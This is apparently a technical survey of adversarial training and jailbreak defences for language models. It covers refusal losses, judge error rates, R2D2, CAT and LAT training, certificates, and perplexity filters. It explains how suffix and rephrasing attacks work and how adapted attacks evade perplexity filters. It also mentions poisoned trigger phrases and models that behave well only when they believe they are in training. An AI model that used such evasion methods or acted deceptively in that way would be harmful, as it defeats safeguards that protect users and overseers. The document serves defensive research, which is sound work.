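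When an attack rewrites a harmful request into a harmless question, the toward part of the loss still trains the model to refuse it. The away part has little effect, because the model is already unlikely to give the harmful answer $\hat y$ to such a question. The utility part can counteract this over-refusal only if the ordinary data $D_u$ contains similar questions.

Sharma and colleagues filter out rewritten prompts that lose the original request's intent when they build their automated tests. They give the original and the rewritten request to a model without safety training, compare the answers, and drop the rewrite if the answers don't overlap enough. A developer could apply the same check to training prompts. The check will also drop some rewrites that keep their intent but confuse the model used for the check, such as those in a difficult cipher, though a stronger model might understand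 them.

Hu and colleagues don't require a prompt to resemble any original request. They start from a harmful answer, generate 1,000 prompts that might lead to it, and keep the 16 whose answers a judge scores as most harmful. To test this selection, they also trained a model on the 16 lowest-scoring prompts. At equal levels of compliance with harmless requests, that model resisted 39% of attacks, compared with 78% for the model trained on the highest-scoring prompts. Training on prompts that don't produce harm is evidently a poor use of effort. But selecting prompts by their answers can also include an innocent question that happened to get a dangerous reply, and the model should learn to answer that question safely rather than refuse it.

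### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI built its safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, around this distinction. Yuan and colleagues motivate the method with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to either answer or refuse, gave full details when the prompt read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter version. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so judging prompts by their apparent intent mostly favored users who worded them better.

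The newer method scores the answer for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and trains the model on the reward

$$r = h\cdot s.$$

The model earns the highest reward by giving as much help as the rules permit, as these invented scores illustrate. A complete answer to a dangerous request might have $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h=0.2$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.6.

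OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe. Under its earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model refused if a prompt sought "advice or instructions" or came too close to doing so. Under the later test, "meaningful facilitation", an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. Detailed instructions now count as harmful even when the user sounds legitimate, while general information about crime no longer does.

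Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were matched except for safe-completion training. The model with that training gave safer answers to ambiguous prompts, and the two were similarly safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. The test used a sample of real ChatGPT prompts rather than prompts found by searching for the model's weaknesses, so it gives little evidence about worst-case robustness.

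A developer could use the idea in worst-case fine-tuning by replacing the fixed refusal $y_s$ with the best permitted answer to each attack prompt. Training on a rewritten prompt that had lost its harmful intent would then do less damage, because the target would be an ordinary helpful answer. However, the developer would need a way to produce and grade a suitable answer for every prompt the search finds. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, which keeps the distinction between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

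Judging only the model's answer can produce the wrong label when the user supplies the harmful text. Suppose someone pastes in a threatening letter in a language they can't read and asks for a translation. An accurate translation contains a threat, but the person asking may be the target of that threat. A judge that sees only the output would label the translation a failure, and training on that label would teach the model to refuse people who need help.

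A better test is how much the answer adds to what the user already has. Translating the letter for its recipient helps them understand it but adds hardly any capacity for harm. Translating a weapons manual gives its reader instructions they couldn't use before, and translating propaganda may give it a new audience. The developer also can't exempt all text that the user supplies, because attackers can hide a request in it, as in the scattered prompts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. For the most severe harms, a blunt rule may be acceptable. The prompt that Sharma and colleagues use for their input classifier flags any conversation that contains or requests information useful for chemical weapons. A rule like this for violence or hate speech in general would block translators, moderators and victims.

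### What the judge's mistakes do to training

A judge has to apply the developer's rules to thousands of answers, so however careful the rules are, the harm set in practice is whatever the judge accepts. Boreiko and colleagues, whose main experiments concern filters for improbable text, also measured how much judges differ. Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers by hand, without knowing which model or attack had produced each one. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was both harmful and relevant to the request.

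One study tested Llama 3 70B as a judge of harmful answers, using two different prompts. With the prompt from the JailbreakBench test suite, it missed 42% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. With the study's own prompt, it missed 6% and wrongly flagged 10%. HarmBench's specially trained judge missed 18% and wrongly flagged 4%.

The published accuracies imply that roughly 30% of the answers were harmful. On that assumption, the error rates translate into approximate numbers of answers:

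| Judge | Harmful answers missed, of 600 | False alarms, of 1,400 | Apparent attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench prompt | 252 | 42 | 20% |
| HarmBench's judge | 108 | 56 | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B, own prompt | 36 | 140 | 35% |

The apparent success rate nearly doubles from the first row to the last for the same answers. Part of the difference comes from how the prompts define harm. The JailbreakBench prompt requires specific details that address the request. The prompt by Boreiko and colleagues lists many kinds of harm, including stereotypes, false science and one-sided accounts of certain wars, and they credit this list for the improvement. But members of the same team wrote the prompt and labelled the answers, so the 6% partly measures how closely the judge matches their own view of harm. A developer who considers one-sided history a bad answer but not a harmful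 one would count some of these "successes" as false alarms.

When a judge selects training prompts, as in the method of Hu and colleagues, missing a harmful answer usually keeps the prompt out of training, and the model stays vulnerable to it. If the same judge also scores the final test, the developer won't notice. A false alarm adds a harmless exchange to the training data and teaches the model to refuse. In methods that lower the probability of a fixed answer $\hat y$, the judge has less influence on training, and whoever wrote the harmful answers in the dataset has effectively chosen which harms count.

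Searching for the worst case makes false alarms more of a problem than the table suggests. Suppose a search tries 20 prompts that all produce harmless answers, and the judge's errors are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the chance that the judge counts at least one answer as a success is $1-0.97^{20}$, or 46%. With a rate of 10%, it is 88%. Real errors aren't independent, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will tend to find whatever the judge gets wrong. Human attackers also found such errors in Anthropic's contest, where long answers full of loosely related technical detail earned points.

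If a judge occasionally misses a harmful answer, repeated attempts can make up for it because a later prompt may produce an answer that the judge detects, but more attempts won't help with a kind of harm that the judge's instructions leave out. A developer choosing a judge should therefore compare its errors by category of harm as well as overall. The developer should also have people check the answers that the search ranked highest, because a random sample would contain too few of the mistakes that end up in training.

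## Admitting arbitrary token strings and embedding perturbations

After deciding which requests and answers count as harmful, a developer still has to choose the prompts in $N(x)$. The most cautious choice is every string of tokens the model can read. A guarantee over this set would mean that no message gets a harmful answer. It would cover suffixes, rephrasings, ciphers and attacks nobody has invented yet, so the developer wouldn't have to predict what attackers will try.

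Running attacks can't establish such a guarantee. Chen and colleagues explain that a successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed it. Attack results therefore put an upper limit on a model's worst-case robustness. A lower limit requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within a stated range can succeed.

Certificates for text are still very limited. Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which label prompts as harmful or safe, and they do it by adding randomness. In the simplest version, the defence hides each token of the prompt with probability $q$, shows the detector what is left, and averages the detector's scores over many repetitions. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens. With probability $q^d$ the defence happens to hide all of them, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the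 attack. If the average score for the original request is $p$, the score for the altered one is therefore at least

$$p-(1-q^d).$$

Suppose a defence hides 90% of a request's tokens, and its detector still gives the original request an average score of 0.99. If the detector flags anything above 0.5, an attacker cannot evade it by changing six tokens, because the score stays above 0.52. With seven changes, the guarantee no longer holds. The detector also has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens, which is difficult.

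Chen and colleagues used a different scheme, which swaps tokens for random ones, to certify a detector built on Llama 3 8B against changes to 6.41 suffix tokens on average. Their own attacks use 20 suffix tokens and failed on 62% to 88% of requests against models with random defences of this kind. The team doesn't treat this as evidence of robustness, since randomness can make a working attack hard to find without removing it. The certificate also covers only the detector's label, not what a chat model would answer.

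### Whether any model can be safe on every string

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that training can't deliver safety over every string if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over sentences. For a given kind of behaviour, such as politeness, each sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). They then split the model's distribution $P$ into two parts:

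$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved part, $P_+$ is a well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small.

A prompt can make the weight on the ill-behaved part, $P_-$, large again. A prompt that reads like text from $P_-$ is evidence that the text comes from $P_-$, so the model's prediction of the next sentence shifts towards $P_-$. Suppose each sentence of the prompt is typically $e^{\beta}$ times more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, with $\beta > 0$. After $n$ sentences, the odds in favour of $P_-$ have grown from roughly $\alpha$ to roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$, so for any $\alpha > 0$, a long enough prompt makes $P_-$ the more likely source.

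Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $\gamma$ be a negative number that the average score of $P_-$ never exceeds. Then for any small tolerance $t$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+t$, and a sufficient length for it, counted in sentences, is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{t}+\ln 4\Big).$$

Their experiments suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\ln(1/\alpha)=20$, $\beta=5$ and $t=0.1$, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If further training made the ill-behaved part about 20,000 times rarer, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ would rise to 30 and the attacker would need seven sentences. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\ln 100/\beta$ to the required length, which is less than one sentence.

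The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- $\alpha$ must be above zero. A model from which training had removed the behaviour altogether would escape the argument. However, a developer who sees no harmful answer in a million samples has shown only that such answers are rare.
- $P_-$ must behave badly on average after every possible prompt. This is a strong requirement, because a source of text that is dangerous on one subject may be perfectly ordinary on others.
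- Each further sentence must keep separating $P_-$ from $P_+$, however long the prompt already is. Wolf and colleagues show that the separation may fade slowly, but it can't simply stop.
- The attacker must be able to send a long enough prompt to a model with fixed weights. The theorem doesn't cover a filter outside the model, or a service that cuts prompts short.

A length limit would have to be very tight to help by itself. With $\beta=5$ and a limit of 100 sentences, the formula guarantees an attack unless $\alpha$ is below about $10^{-215}$. The length it gives is sufficient, but a cleverer attacker may need less.

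The theorem is harder to test on real models, because nobody knows how to extract $P_-$ from one. As a stand-in for $P_-$, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express an undesirable trait, sampled sentences from the copy, and fed these to the original chat model as a prompt. The original took on the trait after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicts, and a standard system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. The traits were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express without specialised knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that a few sentences would also extract correct instructions for a weapon.

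In conversations, an attacker has to write more to outweigh the model's own polite answers. But Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ to be five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They suggest that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to elicit with the right prompt. They present this as a conjecture, and two traits in one family of models are not much evidence for it.

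The argument gives developers good reason not to promise that a model is safe on every string, but it doesn't justify leaving strange strings out of training, because a model that takes longer to break may still be worth having.

### Training on suffixes

Most developers who train on arbitrary tokens let the attacker choose only a suffix of fixed length. A 32,000-token vocabulary allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens and about $10^{540}$ of 120 tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, so the search finds a bad suffix but almost certainly not the worst one.

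R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, was the first method to make this kind of training work against a range of attacks. It starts from a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with the harmful answer that the attacker wants. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. GCG improves each of them for five search steps against the current model.
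3. The program computes the three-part loss, with the same fixed refusal as the safe answer every time.
4. It updates the model's weights and returns the improved prompts to the pool.

Every 50 training steps, the program also resets a random fifth of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

Keeping the pool saves a lot of computation. At 20 minutes per attack, building eight new prompts for each of 500 training steps would take about 1,300 hours on one A100 processor, whereas the whole R2D2 run took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight A100s). The drawback is that each attack is weak. With these settings, a prompt gets on average only about 55 search steps before the program resets it, compared with 500 steps of GCG in the *MIXAT* tests. These partial attacks were still good enough for training. Full-strength GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8%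 against Llama 2 7B Chat.

The updates matter because the model changes during training. A suffix that worked on the original model may soon stop working, and then the model has little left to learn from it. *MIXAT* reports that, with its own mixture of attacks, using training prompts only from attacks on the original model raised the at-least-one ASR from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr 7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

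### How long the suffix should be

The longer the suffix, the more the attacker can do with it, so it seems natural to train on suffixes as long as the ones attackers will use. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that much shorter ones will do. If $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ the length in the attack, they expect robustness to depend on the ratio

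$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

For example, a model trained on 20 tokens and attacked with 120 has a ratio of $\sqrt{120}/20\approx 0.55$. A model trained on 10 tokens has the same ratio when the attacker uses 30. If the training length doubles, the attack can be four times as long at the same ratio.

What Fu and colleagues proved concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. It is a linear transformer, a single layer of the attention mechanism that language models use, without the usual nonlinear steps. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, each consisting of $d$ input numbers and the correct output, and then a new case for the model to solve. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift the inputs of each by a limited distance, with the aim of making the model's prediction as wrong as possible. After training, the average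 squared error under attack is at most of the order of

$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term is $N^2$ times the fourth power of the ratio above, so keeping the ratio fixed stops the term from growing as attacks get longer. The term can still be large because of the factor $N^2$. The upper limit on the error may also be far above the actual error, and the proof replaces the true training problem with an easier one whose loss is always at least as high. Fu and colleagues defend the analogy with language models by pointing out that choosing a token resembles moving a vector by a limited distance. This is reasonable as motivation but proves nothing about chat models.

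The experiments are more directly useful. Fu and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack was also GCG, its success rate rose with the ratio in all five models, and the correlations were above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced success rates by at least 30% for attack suffixes of up to 120 tokens.

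The pattern was less regular with other suffix attacks. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 under one of them and zero under another. In some cases the correlation was low because training had succeeded in pushing the success rate close to zero at every length, leaving little variation to correlate.

These correlations are only weak evidence for the square root. If longer attacks succeed more often and training on longer attacks helps, the success rate will also rise with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ and with many other formulas. The practical finding that training on 20-token suffixes helps against much longer ones doesn't depend on which formula is right.

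Training time grows more slowly than suffix length. Training Vicuna 7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 and 20.4 hours with 50, so a developer who has time to train with 20 tokens probably has time for 50. But longer suffixes don't help against other kinds of attack. Against PAIR, which rephrases requests, models trained on 50 tokens did no better than those trained on 10 or 20.

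### Perturbing embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the first of two methods by Xhonneux and colleagues, replaces the slow search over suffixes with a fast search over perturbations of the token embeddings. For a harmful request of $n$ tokens, the attack adds a shift $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of each token $i$.

The attack starts from the request and repeats one step:

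$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ shows whether increasing each number in each vector would make the harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely. The attack moves every number by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that makes $\hat y$ more likely, and a shift that becomes longer than $\varepsilon$ is usually shortened again. After ten steps, training continues with R2D2's three-part loss, except for Xhonneux and colleagues' changes to the away part.

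They set $\varepsilon$ relative to the average length of the model's token vectors, using 0.05 for Mistral 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. In a test of their second method, CAPO, a single large step gave about as much robustness as ten small ones, with a slightly worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The number of steps also limits the attacker, since ten steps of size $\eta$ can't move any coordinate of an embedding by more than $10\eta$. A developer could therefore set $\varepsilon$ to infinity and let the steps alone define the constraint set.

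Most points in the ball $B(x,\varepsilon)$ match no text, and at these radii the ball may not contain any text except the original request. Two token vectors of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.41 average lengths apart, which is fourteen times the largest radius above. Some pairs of tokens are closer than that, but a rephrasing would need many such pairs at once. A rephrasing also usually changes the number and order of the tokens, whereas the attack can only shift the vectors of the tokens already there. So the set leaves out nearly all the prompts that people type.

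It is therefore a little surprising that CAT helps at all against attacks in text. Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without any attack and found no gain in robustness, which is some evidence that the perturbations are responsible. They also found that the CAPO versions of Gemma that resisted embedding attacks better also resisted GCG better, with a correlation of 0.99. This is encouraging, but a handful of versions of one small model can't establish a general rule. In *MIXAT*'s tests, CAT protected models much better against suffixes than against several kinds of rephrasing.

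A larger ball wouldn't solve this. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ between 0.00125 and 0.3 on Gemma, larger values made the model more robust but less useful, and the most robust models were no longer useful. Even 0.3 is well short of the distance between typical tokens, so the model stops being useful before the ball is large enough to reach a real rephrasing.

### Perturbing hidden states, and inputs nobody can produce

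Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts vectors between the model's layers, rather than before the first layer as CAT does. Each layer computes new vectors, called hidden states, from the previous ones. LAT alters some of these hidden states, and the remaining layers have to produce a safe answer from the altered state.

The likely advantage is that later layers depend less on exact wording. Two prompts with similar meanings may produce similar hidden states even if they share no words, so a small shift in those states could have the same effect as completely rewriting the text. But the set still contains states that no prompt can produce, and a given radius is even harder to interpret than it is for embeddings.

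LAT's results also depend on how the developer sets it up. *MIXAT* reports an at-least-one ASR of 40% for a Llama 3 8B model released by LAT's developers, and 67.5% for a model that the testers trained with the public code. Published results may not carry over, so anyone who plans to use LAT should expect to spend time on the settings.

The idea of training against situations that no search can construct is older than these methods. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker only has to describe an input that would make the model misbehave, without producing one. An overseer then estimates how likely the model would be to act unacceptably on an input matching that description, and training penalises the model accordingly.

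An attacker might need to describe an input because nobody can write it out. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of a certain enormous number, and then does something dangerous. No attacker can include the factors in a prompt, because nobody can compute them, but an attacker can easily write "a prompt that contains the factors of this number". Hubinger was mainly concerned with models that behave well because they believe they are in training, and would behave differently if given convincing evidence that they were not. Ordinary worst-case training can't catch such a model if the developer can't fake that evidence.

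The overseer can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist and has to judge from the model's internal workings what it would do. LAT is a crude substitute that alters the model's internal state directly, without an input that would cause that state, and checks the answer. The altered state may not resemble the one that the real evidence would cause.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it later sees a secret trigger phrase. Casper and colleagues proposed LAT for this type of problem in 2024 and found, according to Xhonneux and colleagues, that in some cases it made models more likely to forget such triggers. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, so the constraint set covers a prompt that a search over text would be very unlikely to find. But removing a planted trigger is a much simpler problem than correcting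 a model that reasons about whether it is in training.

### What the searches cost

The main practical argument for embedding perturbations is that they take less compute. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for R2D2 to update one attack, and 20 for CAT. *MIXAT* estimates a smaller difference in total cost for Zephyr 7B. The method it proposes, mixed adversarial training, applies embedding perturbations to a mixture of original and rephrased requests.

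| Method | What the search changes | Hardware and time | Training steps | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Suffix tokens | 8 A100s, 16 h | 2,000 | $192 |
| CAT | Input embeddings | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20 |
| LAT | Hidden states | 1 H200, 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8.30 |
| Mixed adversarial training | Embeddings of original and rephrased requests | 2 A100s, 4 h | 300 | $11.20 |
| The same, with suffixes in 10% of samples | Suffix tokens as well | 1 H200, 16 h | 300 | $80.20 |

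The R2D2 row uses the hardware and time that Mazeika and colleagues reported, although they give 500 training steps instead of 2,000. Their run also started from a model that hadn't yet learned to chat, so part of the $192 paid for ordinary training. CAT saves money by training only a small set of added weights. The choice of constraint set therefore explains only part of the roughly tenfold difference in cost between the two methods.

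Mixed adversarial training costs less in total than CAT because it takes 300 steps instead of 760, although each step costs about 3.7 cents compared with 2.6 cents for CAT. LAT has the lowest total cost for the same reason, even though each of its steps costs about 8 cents.

The last row shows most clearly how much suffixes add to the cost of training. Mixed training without suffixes cost $10.60. Adding them to a tenth of the samples on the same H200 processor raised the cost by almost $70, or 87% of the new total, even though each search ran for only 100 steps. The proportional increase was similar for Qwen2.5-14B, from about $30 to $243.

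These are small sums for a company that trains its own models. Costs in these tests grew roughly in proportion to model size. If that continued, a run with suffixes would cost about $12,000 for a model 50 times as large as Qwen2.5-14B. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, and a longer list of requests or a more thorough search would raise the figure. Still, computing cost alone is a poor reason for a large developer to leave suffixes out of a final training run. Cost matters more to small research groups and to anyone who must repeat the training many times to find a good radius or mixture of attacks.

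## Limiting attacks by fluency or perplexity

A suffix search mostly finds gibberish, such as scraps of code next to half-words from several languages. A developer who expects nobody to send such text, or who plans to block it, can restrict $N(x)$ to fluent prompts. This requires a measure of fluency that a program can apply to huge numbers of candidates, usually perplexity.

### Measuring how improbable a text is

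A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is the geometric mean of the inverses of these probabilities. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, the same as for a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Under a good model, ordinary prose has much lower perplexity than gibberish.

Boreiko and colleagues use one of the simplest possible language models, a bigram model, which looks back only one token. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. If $C(a,b)$ is the number of times token $b$ follows token $a$, and $C(a)$ is the number of times $a$ occurs, the model's probability is

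$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}.$$

They also add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens $w_1,\dots,w_8$ contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A window slides along the prompt one token at a time, and the prompt passes only if every window's perplexity is below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ten million windows of ordinary text would pass.

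Suppose six of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of 1/1,000 and the seventh has a probability of $1/10^9$. The perplexity is $10^{27/7}$, or about 7,200, and the window passes. If a second pair also has a probability of $1/10^9$, the perplexity rises to $10^{33/7}$, or about 52,000, and the window fails. The limit therefore allows an occasional odd pair, such as one caused by a typing error or a rare surname, but not several close together.

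The test is also very lenient. The counts use a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token the same probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is under the threshold. A window fails only if its pairs are, on average, less likely than a uniformly random guess from the vocabulary, so text can pass without being fluent.

A filter could instead average over the whole prompt, but an attacker could then dilute a strange passage with ordinary text. Suppose a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of one million follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 4,500. Adding another 160 ordinary tokens lowers that to about 59, although the suffix hasn't changed.

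The filter worked less well when it counted sequences longer than token pairs. Most sequences of five or six tokens in a new text don't occur even in very large collections, so ordinary writing starts to look as rare as gibberish. Looking up a pair in a table also takes almost no time, anyone can see which pair made a prompt fail the filter, and the limit is the same for every model under test.

### What the limit does to attacks

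Boreiko and colleagues tested the limit on 300 HarmBench requests, ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and five attacks. GCG and PRS search for suffixes. PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST are designed to produce more natural text. AutoDAN evolves a passage that precedes the request, and BEAST extends the request with tokens that the model considers likely. The researchers also adapted each attack to the filter, mainly by making it discard candidates that the filter would reject. The table shows success rates averaged over the ten models.

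| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% for GCG in the middle column, but this is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1%.)

The filter stops nearly all unadapted suffix attacks but does little against adapted ones. PRS remains far stronger than the attacks designed to produce natural text.

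The effect also varies a lot between models. Adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama 2 7B, down from 82% without the filter. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B account for three quarters of the total reduction across the ten models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell only from 97% to 96%. Successful attacks on that model used more common pairs even before adaptation, and Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained it against gibberish. If so, the training changed which suffixes work but did not make working suffixes rare.

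The adapted suffixes are still nonsense. In one example, the original suffix mixes several alphabets with bits of code, while the adapted one consists mostly of common English words in no sensible order. For PRS on Llama 2 7B, adaptation reduced the median bigram perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit. Nothing in the search favors suffixes that are more natural than the filter requires.

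A stricter threshold helps more. In a smaller test with 50 requests, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B when the filter let only 95% of ordinary text pass. But prompts tuned on Llama 2 7B also worked well on several larger models, including versions of GPT-4, and tightening the threshold didn't generally reduce this transfer. An attacker can therefore use a small public model to prepare attacks that pass the filter before trying them on a commercial one.

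Many filters use the perplexity that the defended model assigns to the prompt. Although this model uses far more context than a table of pairs, filtering with it did not reduce the attack's success rate any further. On the same 50 requests, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against Llama 2 7B with either kind of filter, compared with 90% without one. Both filters let 99.9% of ordinary prompts through. The attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the filter that used the model's own perplexity, because the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate.

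Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation gives a false sense of security, since a tester with limited compute may stop before finding an attack that exists. Requiring more computation could still offer some protection if the threat model limits the attacker's compute, but the amount required here is small. The median attack took about $2.3\times10^{17}$ operations, which an A100 processor could do in 12 or 13 minutes at its top speed.

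### Why the filters of 2023 looked better

Early results were much more encouraging. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters on five models, using each model to compute the perplexity of its own inputs. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, an earlier test set, so all of those requests passed when no attack suffix was added. The filters caught practically every GCG suffix.

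They then adapted the attack by adding the suffix's perplexity to the loss that GCG minimises, but GCG couldn't find suffixes that were both probable and effective. With a small weight on perplexity, the attack almost always got past a filter on the whole prompt but got past a filter on ten-token windows only 20% of the time. With larger weights, the attack worked less well than sending the harmful request with no suffix.

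The attack was weaker and the filter stricter than in later tests. The whole-prompt filters rejected 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filters rejected 8.9%. Both rates are worse for users than the 95% threshold in the later tests, where PRS also struggled. Jain and colleagues called losing one harmless prompt in ten untenable and suggested using the filter to flag prompts for further checks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of such attacks and defences, reports that Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed another perplexity filter in 2023, also found that relying on perplexity alone could produce many false alarms.

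Jain and colleagues attributed the attack's failure to weak search methods for text and left open whether better ones would appear. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) soon provided evidence that they would. The only forbidden output in this test is the word "purple", so there is no dispute about what counts as harm. A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary prompts from unadapted attacks, but adapted attacks had much lower perplexity than the ordinary prompts. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because it would have rejected the ordinary prompts first.

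### What the limit costs ordinary users

Boreiko and colleagues set their threshold on individual windows of text, so they also checked it on complete prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Again, 99.9% passed, which means the filter would reject about 1,000 of every million similar prompts.

But Alpaca prompts average only about 30 tokens, and the filter rejects a prompt if it contains even one strange window. A prompt of 30 tokens has 23 windows, while one of 1,000 tokens has 993. If strange windows occurred independently and at the same rate in both, the filter would reject about 4% of the longer prompts. In real text, strange windows may cluster, as in a pasted table or a list of part numbers, so a developer whose users paste in documents should measure the rejection rate on those documents.

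The cost also falls very unevenly across languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 HarmBench requests and counted how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0% |
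| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0% |

In English, the filter rejected one request (0.3%). The translated requests were harmful, but the filter doesn't measure meaning, so it would probably reject harmless requests in similar language at least as often. Boreiko and colleagues built the counts from a collection that is officially English-only, and they say languages with many word forms are harder. The results fit this explanation for Finnish and Hungarian but not for Turkish or Russian. The way the vocabulary splits text in different alphabets may also matter. If it breaks Chinese text into small pieces that recur constantly, most pairs will look common, and the filter may accept Chinese gibberish as readily as ordinary Chinese. A test on ordinary requests can't show whether this happens.

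A limit used only in training doesn't block Finnish users' prompts, but it does leave those users with somewhat less protection. More than two thirds of the plain Finnish requests fall outside the constraint set, so the search can't use them and the model gets little training in refusing them, though an attacker can still send them. A developer who serves several languages would need separate counts and thresholds for each, or would at least need to check which requests the limit removes.

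### Rejecting candidates or penalising them

A training program can impose a fluency limit in two ways. It can reject every candidate above a threshold, as the adapted attacks do, or it can subtract a penalty from the attacker's score when a prompt is improbable. With a penalty, the attacker looks for the prompt with the highest value of

$$\log h(x)+\lambda\log p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the probability that the judge rates the model's answer as harmful, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of the whole prompt under a reference language model, usually the attacker's own model before training. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a score of this form to train a language model that writes attack prompts.

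The weight $\lambda$ acts as a soft threshold. Suppose a plainly worded prompt has $\log p_{\text{ref}}=-30$ and gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, while an oddly worded prompt has $\log p_{\text{ref}}=-80$ and gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. Switching to the odd prompt raises the attacker's objective by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in the harm term and lowers it by $50\lambda$ in the fluency term. The attacker therefore prefers the odd prompt only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.044.

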